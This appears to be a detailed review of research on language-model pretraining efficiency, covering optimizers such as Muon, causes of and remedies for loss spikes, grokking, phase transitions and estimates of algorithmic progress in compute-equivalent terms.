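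Batch size may explain much of the disagreement between studies. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* found that two refinements of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to the small batches in its most carefully tuned runs, which held 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, compared with at least 400,000 in their own runs. Small batches favour optimizers that average away the noise in the gradient. Moonshot used between 800,000 and 2 million tokens per batch and reported a larger gain than Wen and colleagues did. If this pattern holds, small experiments could underestimate Muon's value to a frontier lab, even though they overestimate the value of many other methods.

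The best optimizer also depends on the amount of training data. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon was best at up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but SOAP overtook it with more data than that. SOAP rotates each gradient into the matrix's main directions, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. Recent open models train on several hundred tokens for each weight they use per token, which is in the range where SOAP did better. Khona and colleagues also found a slight advantage for SOAP over Muon, but SOAP needs much more memory, and they had to modify it before it could train a model of 8 billion weights without diverging.

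Muon probably reduces the cost of training, but it has not been shown to reliably halve that cost at frontier scale. The gain from a better optimizer does not necessarily shrink as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues found that Adam's advantage over SGD stayed about the same as their transformers grew, although the largest had only 29 million weights.

### Theory and trial and error

Adam grew out of practical methods that used only the sign of the gradient, such as RPROP from 1993. Researchers later explained Adam as steepest descent with a limit on each weight.

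Theory contributed more to Muon. In 2015, David Carlson and colleagues derived an update with equal singular values from a mathematical bound on the loss, but they applied it to other kinds of network. Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, came from the theory of convex problems, in which the loss has a single valley. In 2024, Bernstein and Newhouse showed that Shampoo with its running averages turned off makes all singular values of the update equal, and they suggested Newton-Schulz iteration as a fast way to do this. Jordan presented Muon within weeks.

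But theory alone had not been enough. In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a similar optimizer that equalized each gradient's singular values before averaging the gradients, and well-tuned SGD with momentum beat it. Jordan found that averaging first worked better. He also chose the iteration's coefficients by an ad hoc search, and found by experiment that AdamW should train the output layer, which the theory did not predict. When larger runs went wrong, Moonshot discovered that Muon needed weight decay. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) still describes Muon's role as insufficiently understood, partly because studies often combine it with other techniques.

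AI agents now do some of the trial and error. In May 2026, Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported that agents had made about 10,000 runs in a contest to reach a target loss in the fewest steps by changing the optimizer and related settings. The runs used about 14,000 GPU-hours and lowered the record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to come up with new ones.

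## What have small models taught about failures in large training runs?

A better optimizer saves compute only if the run stays stable, and large runs can fail with settings that work well in small ones. In a loss spike, the training loss jumps within a few steps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Chinese Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which pass quickly and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower a model's test results almost to the level of random guessing. In a slow divergence, the loss stops falling and then climbs steadily.

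Numerical overflow happens when a value exceeds the largest number its format can hold, which is 65,504 in the older of the two common 16-bit formats. The chip records the value as infinite, and the error spreads through later calculations. The newer format, bfloat16, covers almost the same range as 32-bit numbers, so it rarely overflows, but it keeps only two or three significant digits.

### Restarts and skipped data

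Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022 with 540 billion weights, had about 20 loss spikes during training. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. The team that trained Meta's OPT model lowered the learning rate before restarting.

Later experiments weaken the case for skipping batches, because they suggest that bad data alone does not cause the spikes. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, provoked spikes in small models and found that skipping the triggering batches only postponed the next spike. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports spikes that could not be traced to particular examples and that occurred with several random orderings of the data. A batch may set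 off a spike, but the weights and the optimizer's running averages seem to determine whether the network is vulnerable.

Restarts are still routine in large training runs. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the university that trained K2-V2, documents six runs. The largest model has 375 billion weights, uses 23 billion of them for each token and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team found 376 loss spikes in its run, defined as rises of more than five times the typical fluctuation above the recent median. Of these, 222 were in stretches of training that the team later discarded. It rolled the run back 40 times, and the deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens.

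In one case, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of the first phase. The team restarted the run from step 199,500, but the loss kept spiking at almost the same place until they went back to step 196,000. Training then got past that point but ran into trouble about 1,000 steps later, and the team restarted it more than 40 times from a single saved copy before another rollback solved the problem. The size of the gradient gave little warning, because it was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have begun.

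Model size was a poor predictor of stability. The 7-billion-weight model needed 43 rollbacks and the 32-billion-weight model needed 13, though both trained on the same batches in the same order. The smaller model's learning rate was twice as high, which may partly explain the difference. But a 3.7-billion-weight model had an even higher learning rate and needed only one rollback.

### Reproducing two failures in small models

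In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to study such problems with less compute. They trained language models at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and found that high rates made small models fail in two ways that other teams had seen in large ones.

One failure begins in the attention logits, the scores a model gets by multiplying queries and keys. The softmax function turns these logits into shares that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Two tokens with logits of 2 and 1 get shares of 73 and 27 percent. If both logits grow tenfold, the first token gets 99.995 percent. Small changes in the logits then barely affect the shares, so almost no gradient passes back through the softmax.

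Attention logits can grow quickly because doubling both the query weights and the key weights quadruples the logits. Wortsman and colleagues found that the queries and keys had become longer, not better aligned with each other.

The remedy is query-key normalization, which Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced after this failure appeared in a vision model with 22 billion weights. It rescales each query and key to a standard size before multiplying them. If each contains 64 numbers, the logit cannot exceed √64 = 8, apart from a learned scaling factor. A model of 1.2 billion weights trained successfully with this change even at a learning rate of 0.3. Without it, the highest workable rate fell as models grew, so a large model can fail at a rate that works for a small one.

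The other failure begins in the last layer, which gives every possible next token an output logit. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss does nothing to stop them from drifting together. In a model with only 2.4 million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, they became very negative towards the end of training and the loss diverged. The PaLM team's remedy, called z-loss, adds a penalty:

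total loss = ordinary loss + 0.0001 × (log Z)²

Z-loss is a penalty that grows as log Z moves away from zero, where Z is the total that softmax divides by. The penalty is negligible when log Z is 1 but adds 1 to the loss when log Z reaches 100 or −100. In the small models trained without weight decay, the failure occurred at every size, and z-loss prevented it.

Chen and colleagues traced the damage to rounding. A uniform drift in the logits would do no harm in exact arithmetic, but bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. For example, logits of 1.5 and 2.25 make the second token about twice as likely as the first. If both drift up by 300, they round to 302 and the tokens become equally likely.

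Adam helps cause the drift. With SGD, the changes to the output weights cancel across the vocabulary, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so the changes no longer cancel.

When Chen and colleagues lowered the precision of the output layer, models with 28 million weights failed earlier, while 32-bit numbers kept training stable. Such failures can come very late in training. Two runs of a model with 404 million weights looked nearly the same for most of their 96 billion tokens, but then the one with the higher learning rate got steadily worse and never recovered. Using SGD with momentum for the output layer prevented the problem. These runs used high learning rates and no weight decay, so production models are probably less at risk, although longer training makes the drift worse.

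### Predicting a failure

To compare how stable different models were, Wortsman and colleagues trained each one at seven learning rates and calculated its learning-rate sensitivity:

sensitivity = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, and ℓ* is the lowest of these losses. A diverged run is counted as having a loss of at most ℓ₀, the loss before training. Suppose ℓ₀ is 10.4 and a model reaches its best loss of 3.0 at five of the seven rates but diverges at the other two. Its sensitivity is 2 × (10.4 − 3.0) / 7, or about 2.1. A low sensitivity does not guarantee a good model, because a model that learned nothing at any rate would have a sensitivity of zero.

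Query-key normalization and a longer warmup both made models considerably less sensitive to the learning rate, with the warmup helping especially in larger models. Sensitivity still rose with model size, and it rose faster when models were made deeper than when they were made wider. muP kept the best learning rate steady across model sizes but did not reduce sensitivity or remove the need for query-key normalization.

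Wortsman and colleagues then predicted that a model would fail before they trained it. For each learning rate, they recorded the largest attention logit after 2,000 steps in models of different sizes and fitted a curve relating it to model size. Every run with a logit above 10,000 had diverged. They predicted from the curve that, at a learning rate of 0.01, a model with 4.8 billion weights and no query-key normalization would exceed that level. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

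They also tested whether they could have used a small model to find the level at which attention logits become dangerous. In a network with 10 million weights, they forced the logits to chosen sizes. The loss worsened when the logits reached around 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than for a model with no attention or other internal layers.

Extrapolating from small models also exposed a problem with AdamW's ε, the tiny number that prevents division by zero. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, and approached the default ε of 10⁻⁸. AdamW's update is half its intended size when a weight's gradient holds steady at ε, and about 9 percent of its intended size when the gradient holds steady at a tenth of ε. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-weight model.

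The divergence prediction is impressive, but it is a single case at a learning rate far above normal practice. The learning rate of the largest K2-Horizon model peaked at 0.00014, about a seventieth of the rate in that test. Wortsman and colleagues also concentrated on slow divergence, whereas the K2-Horizon team mostly dealt with sudden spikes.

### The edge of stability

Research on sudden loss spikes starts from the case of a bowl-shaped loss, where gradient descent with learning rate η diverges if the curvature exceeds 2/η. A real network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest of these is called the sharpness.

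Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks by plain gradient descent, using all the training data at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there. If η is 0.01, this limit is 200. Once the sharpness passed the limit, the weights swung back and forth more and more widely, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training recovered, and the loss continued to fall over longer periods. When the researchers lowered the learning rate, the sharpness rose again to the new, higher limit.

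A network with two weights shows how overshooting can correct itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses such a network to illustrate a loss spike. The calculation is simplest if the output is f = w₁w₂ and the target is zero, so that the loss is ½f². The curvature near the bottom is S = w₁² + w₂², and one step of gradient descent gives

f ← f(1 − ηS + η²f²)
S ← S − ηf²(4 − ηS)

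When f is small, it grows from step to step if S is above 2/η, just as in the bowl. But S falls as long as it is below 4/η, and it falls faster as f gets larger. With η = 1, the stability limit is 2. Starting from f = 0.1 and S = 3 gives:

| Step | Loss | Curvature S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 0.415 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.71 |
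| 6 | 0.009 | 0.33 |

The loss rises about 80-fold, but the large swings move the weights to a flatter region, where training is stable again. If S started above 4, the curvature would rise along with the loss and training would diverge.

Adam has a related limit. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that the sharpness, measured after applying Adam's rescaling of each weight, settles at about 38/η with Adam's usual momentum setting. The limit is higher than 2/η because Adam averages recent gradients, and gradients that point in opposite directions on successive steps partly cancel. Adam can also adjust its rescaling instead of moving to a flatter region, so it can continue into regions that plain gradient descent could not enter.

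This suggests why spikes depend on how many steps Adam averages squared gradients over. With a long average, its rescaling adjusts slowly, and the updates can be too large for a while. *COPUS* attributes some of its own spikes to this delay, because they came just after the batch size and learning rate increased. The chemistry model's developers eliminated their spikes by shortening the average and changing where the network normalizes its values.

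The edge of stability also helps explain warmup. For plain gradient descent, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the limit on sharpness from 2,000 to 200. If the rate rises gradually, many small corrections can reduce the sharpness around the weights before the rate reaches its peak. Wortsman and colleagues cite earlier work by Justin Gilmer and others that found this to be a main reason warmup works.

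The theory is incomplete. The 2021 study could not explain why sharpness rises, and with small batches the sharpness does not settle at 2/η. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists several competing versions of the rule. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites similar behaviour under AdamW in language models of up to 7 billion weights. Its own experiments used Muon without momentum on models of up to 1 billion weights. A version of the sharpness limit still held in those experiments, but successive updates did not reverse direction the way they do in the simple bowl.

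Nobody has established that spikes in the largest runs come from crossing this limit, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists this as an open problem. In *K2-V2*, the learning rate fell over the run, and most spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. The most similar K2-Horizon model kept its learning rate at the peak, and only 52 percent of its spikes came that early. A falling learning rate raises the limit on sharpness, so this pattern fits the theory, but the runs also differed in data and design.

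### Remedies in production models

Developers found query-key normalization and z-loss while dealing with failures in large models. Small models later helped show how these remedies work and when a model needs them. Both have spread to other models. The mixture-of-experts models that Zhou and colleagues compared with muP also rescale queries and keys, and Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues call z-loss a standard safeguard. The open project Marin includes z-loss in its recipe and found that results were substantially worse without it.

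Moonshot needed another method for Kimi K2, which is unrelated to K2-Horizon. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), query-key normalization did not suit the model because its attention design saves memory by not storing complete keys when the model is in use. In a trial that used Muon to train a model with 53 billion weights, attention logits quickly passed 1,000. Moonshot suspects that Muon's updates are more likely than Adam's to strengthen directions that are already strong in the query and key weights.

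Its solution, QK-Clip, checks the largest logit in each attention head after every update. If this logit, S, is above 100, QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(100/S). If S is 400, for example, this halves both sets of weights and brings S back to 100. The rule is slightly different for the actual model because its heads share part of their keys.

During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 percent of the heads needed clipping at least once. After that, the logits stayed below 100 without clipping. Moonshot reported no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens of training. In a test on a model with 3 billion weights, clipping did not worsen the loss. Moonshot did not train a second Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, so how much QK-Clip contributed to the smooth run is unknown.

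### What a stable run is worth

More stable training improves capabilities because a developer can use the compute it saves to train a better model. The K2-Horizon figures give a rough upper bound on how much compute instability wasted. If every rollback of the largest model had gone back as far as the longest one in its phase, the team would have repeated about 164,000 steps, or 36 percent of the final run's length. The real figure is probably much lower, although restarts from the latest saved copy add a little.

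Stability also allows higher learning rates. The chemistry team could prevent spikes by greatly reducing the learning rate, but training then took longer and ended at a higher loss. Small models make such problems affordable to study, even for groups that could never train a large one. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes direct experiments on large runs as too expensive. It instead reports a test on a small model that was made to collapse, and shows that training could resume from an average of three copies saved before the collapse.

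Better methods reduced the losses from failures that developers could often already recover from. PaLM's engineers, for example, finished their run by restarting it and skipping data. These savings therefore do not mean that large models would have been impossible without the research.

For safety, the most relevant result is the successful prediction at 4.8 billion weights. Hobbhahn hoped to predict dangerous properties of a large model before training it, and Wortsman and colleagues did something similar for divergence. They could measure a quantity at every size, it followed a smooth trend, and they knew its danger level from making other models fail. To predict deception in the same way, researchers would need an internal measurement that tracks it and smaller models that already show it. Wortsman and colleagues measured losses, logits and gradients rather than what the models wrote,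 so their experiment is evidence about predicting training failures, not unsafe behaviour.

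## Has research on grokking and training phases led to faster training?

A network can fit its training data almost perfectly, show no sign of having learned the underlying rule, and then learn it suddenly much later. Researchers call this grokking. Grokking interests safety researchers because tests give little warning of an ability that appears abruptly. Several methods shorten the delay, one by a factor of 50, but there is no documented case of a production language model training faster because of this work.

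### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13. They represented each number as an unrelated symbol, trained the network on part of the table of answers and tested it on the rest.

In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It was nearly perfect on that half within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely rose above chance until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. With the usual batch size of 512, the network had by then seen each of its roughly 4,700 training equations about 110,000 times.

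The researchers chose conditions that made the delay long. They trained this network without weight decay, although they found that weight decay helped generalization most. They also used little data. On another task, when the network had 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 percent. With much more of the table, accuracy on the two parts rose almost together.

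Most of the team worked at OpenAI, so the company was well placed to notice if grokking had offered an easy way to speed up pre-training.

### The circuit that forms before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It added numbers modulo 113 by turning them into angles on a circle, so that adding numbers became adding angles. For each possible answer c, it calculated

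cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is correct. The network did this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. One value would not separate the answers well. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. If all five count equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

Once the researchers knew these five frequencies, they could check how much earlier copies of the network relied on them. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network only memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, the circular method grew steadily while the test loss stayed flat. With this general method in place, the network no longer needed the memorized answers. Weight decay then removed them, which caused the sudden drop in test loss.

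*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives this account. It adds an explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in which a memorizing circuit competes with a general one, and weight decay favours the general one because it produces the same answers with smaller weights.

For safety, the work by Nanda and colleagues is a good example of measuring an ability before it shows in behaviour. But they needed the finished network to know what to measure, and they could not predict when the jump in performance would come. The main practical lesson for faster training was to use weight decay, which language model developers already did.

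### Four ways to shorten the delay

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, start from the idea that rapidly changing parts of the gradient lead to memorization and slowly changing parts lead to generalization. Their method adds a multiple of the average recent gradient to the current one:

new gradient = g + λ × (average of the last w gradients)

If a weight's gradient alternates between 1.1 and −0.9, its average is 0.1. With λ = 5, the method adds 0.5 at each step, which raises the average to 0.6 and leaves the size of the swings unchanged. A higher learning rate would have enlarged both the average and the swings.

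On multiplication modulo 97, Grokfast cut the number of steps needed to reach 95 percent accuracy from 39,890 to 2,940. Adding weight decay cut it to about 790, a 50-fold reduction in total. Each step took 2.4 times as long, so training was about 20 times faster in actual time. This version stores the last 100 gradients, which would be impractical for a large model, but a second version stores only one running average.

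The 50-fold figure depends heavily on a slow baseline. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) reports that ordinary AdamW learned multiplication modulo 97 in about 2,250 steps, fewer than Grokfast needed without weight decay. The networks and other settings differed, so this does not show that Grokfast is useless, but it does show how much of a speedup can come from the choice of baseline, as with the optimizers that seemed twice as fast as a poorly tuned AdamW.

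Controlling the size of the weights can remove the delay almost entirely. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, measured size by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Networks with a large norm can easily memorize, but they generalize well only in a narrower range of norms. A network that starts above this range memorizes first and then waits for weight decay to shrink its weights. The wait is roughly

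t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ)

where w₀ is the starting norm, w_c is the norm at which the network generalizes, η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of weight decay. If the norm has to halve and η is 0.001, this takes about 690 steps with γ = 1 and 6,900 with γ = 0.1. The predicted relation between delay and weight decay held over a roughly hundredfold range in modular addition. When the researchers instead started with smaller weights and held the norm constant, training and test accuracy rose together.

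They also produced grokking in an image classifier that does not normally show it, by cutting its training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging its starting weights. Lee and colleagues later tested Grokfast on the same kind of classifier and shortened the delay 22-fold, but this speedup largely undoes a slowdown that researchers had deliberately introduced.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found a different obstacle. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits, which makes it more confident without changing any answer. Eventually the gaps between logits grow too large for softmax to compute accurately. If the correct logit leads another by 17, softmax has to add e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004, to 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the result to 1. When this happens for every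 wrong answer, the loss becomes exactly zero and the correct answer no longer contributes to the gradient, so learning can stop before the network generalizes.

One of their remedies, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. It let networks grok without weight decay, even while their weight norm rose, so shrinking weights cannot be necessary for grokking. The other remedy removes the part of the gradient g that points along the current weights θ:

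g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ

This prevents most of the useless scaling. On subtraction modulo 113, SGD with this change reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps, without an initial period of memorization. Truong provides some support for this account. Changing only the scale of the logits, with the weight norm held fixed, reproduced most of the delay that researchers had attributed to the norm.

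Muon's effect is smaller. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) compared it with AdamW on several small tasks, mostly modular arithmetic. Grokking took an average of 103 passes through the training data with Muon and 153 with AdamW. Wang traced the gain to the equal singular values of Muon's updates, but found that standard Muon was slower than AdamW on subtraction, taking 8,925 steps compared with 5,850.

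| Method | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokfast | Multiplication mod 97 | 39,890 steps | 2,940 steps |
| Grokfast with weight decay | Multiplication mod 97 | 39,890 steps | About 790 steps |
| Constant, smaller weight norm | Addition mod 113 | Long delay | Almost no delay |
| SGD without the scaling direction | Subtraction mod 113 | Usually no generalization without weight decay | Under 400 steps |
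| Muon | Average over small tasks | 153 passes | 103 passes |

A model that reaches an accuracy threshold sooner may also fail to stay above it. Wang tried a version of Muon that needs less computation. It reached 95 percent accuracy about 20 percent sooner than the standard version, but accuracy later collapsed in six of eight runs. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026), all nine Muon configurations learned addition modulo 113 and then lost the ability to generalize.

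### Why the speedups need not transfer

These methods mostly shorten the delay between memorizing and generalizing, so they can save at most the length of that delay. In the Grokfast baseline, the network had memorized its data after about 410 steps, and the delay took up the other 99 percent of the run. Removing it completely would make that run 97 times as fast. If such a delay took up 1 percent of a pre-training run, removing it would save 1 percent of the time.

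Language models usually see most of their training text once or a few times, so they have little chance to memorize it before they learn general patterns. In small experiments, Power and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all found that more data reduced or removed the delay between memorizing and generalizing. This suggests that the delay should be short in language models.

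The numerical failure is also unlikely to take the same form in language models. It begins when a network is right about nearly every training example and can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. A language model cannot reach that point on ordinary text, because several continuations are often reasonable and an overconfident model would be penalized whenever a less likely word came next. Rounding errors can still damage large runs in other ways, as the experiments on drifting output logits showed. *Grokking or Glitching?*, by Liu, Cao and colleagues, links a similar drift to repeated loss spikes in long runs without regularization.

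Averaging old gradients is more likely to be useful. In the small experiments, 100 batches can cover the whole data set about 11 times, so their average captures what the examples have in common. In pre-training, the same number of batches contains mostly new text, and AdamW already averages recent gradients. A longer average may still help. AdEMAMix, a 2024 optimizer, adds one to Adam, and its developers reported that a model with 1.3 billion weights needed about half as many tokens as with AdamW. But they started from the general idea that old gradients are useful, so this isn't clearly a result of grokking research. Wen and colleagues' tests of other optimizers also suggest that the gain would be smaller against a thoroughly tuned baseline.

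Muon is the only one of the four methods that developers are known to use to train large language models. Its use did not come from grokking research, since Moonshot trained Moonlight with it before Tveit and colleagues published their results in April 2025.

### Looking for grokking in real pre-training

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. They counted a text as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low, then looked for later improvement on related test questions. Different groups of text reached a low loss at different times, and related test scores improved after delays of different lengths, so they found no single moment at which the whole model grokked.

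This is weak evidence for grokking in the original sense. OLMoE saw most text only about once, so a text could count as memorized before the model had trained on it, in which case the low loss would already reflect generalization. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also point out that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each copy of the model before testing it, which makes it unclear whether pre-training alone caused the delays.

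Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens of web text. They tested whether the models scored grammatical sentences higher than nearly identical ungrammatical ones, and separated the examples by whether a key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80 percent accuracy on examples with phrases from the training text before they did on the others.

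The gap was larger than random splits of the examples would usually produce. However, phrases that appear in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could itself make them easier. Both groups also reached 80 percent within the first 2,000 steps, so neither had a delay comparable to the one in modular division.

Both studies suggest ways to monitor training. Li and colleagues tracked which experts processed each text and found that similar texts increasingly took similar routes through the model as test scores improved. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that developers could change the data mixture once a skill begins to generalize. That might save compute, but neither study tested this.

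Grokking could become more relevant as developers run out of new text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that training much longer on the same data could improve generalization. This would be valuable, but it would use extra compute to make up for missing data rather than speed up training. It would also have to work with far fewer repetitions than the 110,000 in the original experiment.

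### Phase transitions in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory offers a more general way to look for sudden changes. In this theory, a phase transition occurs when a complicated solution overtakes a simple one as the amount of data grows. To look for similar changes during training, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which is the theory's measure of complexity (λ) near the network's current weights.

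The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the set of nearby good solutions shrinks as the permitted loss, ε, falls. The volume of that set shrinks roughly as ε^λ. For example, if a network has a single weight θ and its loss is θ², the loss stays below 0.0001 when θ is within 0.01 of zero, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is θ⁴, θ only has to be within 0.1 of zero, and λ is 1/4. A lower λ means that the weights can change more without raising the loss much, which the theory treats as a simpler solution.

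In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training a language model with about 3 million weights. Changes in λ helped them divide training into stages. The model learned common word pairs, then longer phrases, and later how to continue patterns from earlier in the text. Tracking λ helps explain what a network learns and when, but it does not make the network learn sooner. It also adds compute, because researchers have to take many noisy steps around each saved copy of the model. No published result shows that tracking λ has led to a faster method for pre-training language models.

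To show convincingly that this research speeds up training, a method from it would have to reach the same loss as well-tuned AdamW or Muon with less total compute, including the compute used for any extra measurements. The comparison would need to use mostly new text and cover several model sizes, the largest with at least a billion weights, and the gain would have to persist as the models grew. For phase transitions, the most direct test would be to change the data or learning rate when a transition is measured, and compare the result with the best fixed schedule. If a developer then reported using such a method in a released model, that would show it had been adopted.

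## How much compute is one training insight worth?

Most single improvements to training are worth less than doubling compute. The largest gains came from a few changes that matter more as models grow. Estimating how much sooner any of these gains would bring more capable AI requires further assumptions, and under realistic ones a useful finding often brings it days earlier.

### Compute-equivalent gain

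Researchers measure a better method by its compute-equivalent gain. Suppose the old method reaches some loss with compute C, and the new method reaches the same loss with a smaller amount, C_new. The gain is

f(C) = C / C_new

so the new method needs C/f(C). CompleteP saved 11.8 percent of the compute, which leaves 88.2 percent, so its gain was 1/0.882, or about 1.13. Multiplying physical compute by the gain gives effective compute. A lab that uses CompleteP with 10²⁵ FLOP has as much effective compute as a lab with 1.13×10²⁵ FLOP and the old method.

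The gain is written as f(C) because it can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted a curve to the rest:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal gives a gain of roughly

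f(C) = 0.00024 × C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's compute. The gain is about 7 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 26 at 10¹⁸, and it rises 3.6-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute. If the two exponents had been equal, the gain would have been the same at every scale.

When the gain changes with scale, its size also depends on which model's compute budget is held fixed. Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3×10²² FLOP as the compute of a notable model in 2023. On these curves, a transformer could match an LSTM trained with that budget using about 360 times less compute, but an LSTM would need about 3,600 times more compute to match a transformer trained with that budget. Gundlach and colleagues' totals for 2023 appear to use the second comparison, which gives the larger number.

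The measured gain also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. Fast growth relative to an old design therefore doesn't show that next year's models will train more efficiently than this year's. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that AI companies compare their methods with their own recent ones every few months, which would make their internal figures much less prone to this problem.

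### The trend from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate of progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a scaling law to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, assuming that better methods make weights and data more useful by a constant factor each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

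Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold. Over eleven years, that is about 2.5-fold a year, slightly slower than halving the compute needed every 8 months. Uncertainty about the rate compounds into an enormous range over the same period. Halving every 14 months gives a gain of about 700-fold, and halving every 5 months gives about 90 million-fold. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute improved performance more than efficiency gains did.

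The estimate relies on models that developers chose to train, not on controlled experiments. If developers with better methods also tended to have larger budgets, a statistical fit can easily attribute some of the gains from compute to the methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note by Whitfill, who argued that correcting for this selection bias may lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. The lower total, 2,200-fold, would still mean that efficiency doubled every year.

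### A few large changes and many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
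| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Best instead of worst common learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 |

The combined gain from these changes is smaller than the product of their separate gains. The separate estimates, including the one for switching from LSTMs to an early transformer, multiply to a gain of 21.7 times, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. For four changes made after the first transformers, the product is 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare testing an old component in a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates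 what the modern engine contributes by itself. For the same reason, a lab that adopts CompleteP, Muon and a better data filter may gain less than the separate results suggest.

Even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers, the total gain at small scale was only about 76-fold. To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule gave a 352-fold gain, and moving to Chinchilla's rule gave another 3.7-fold. All the other changes together added 2.6-fold. The product is about 3,360-fold, which is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate from Ho and colleagues.

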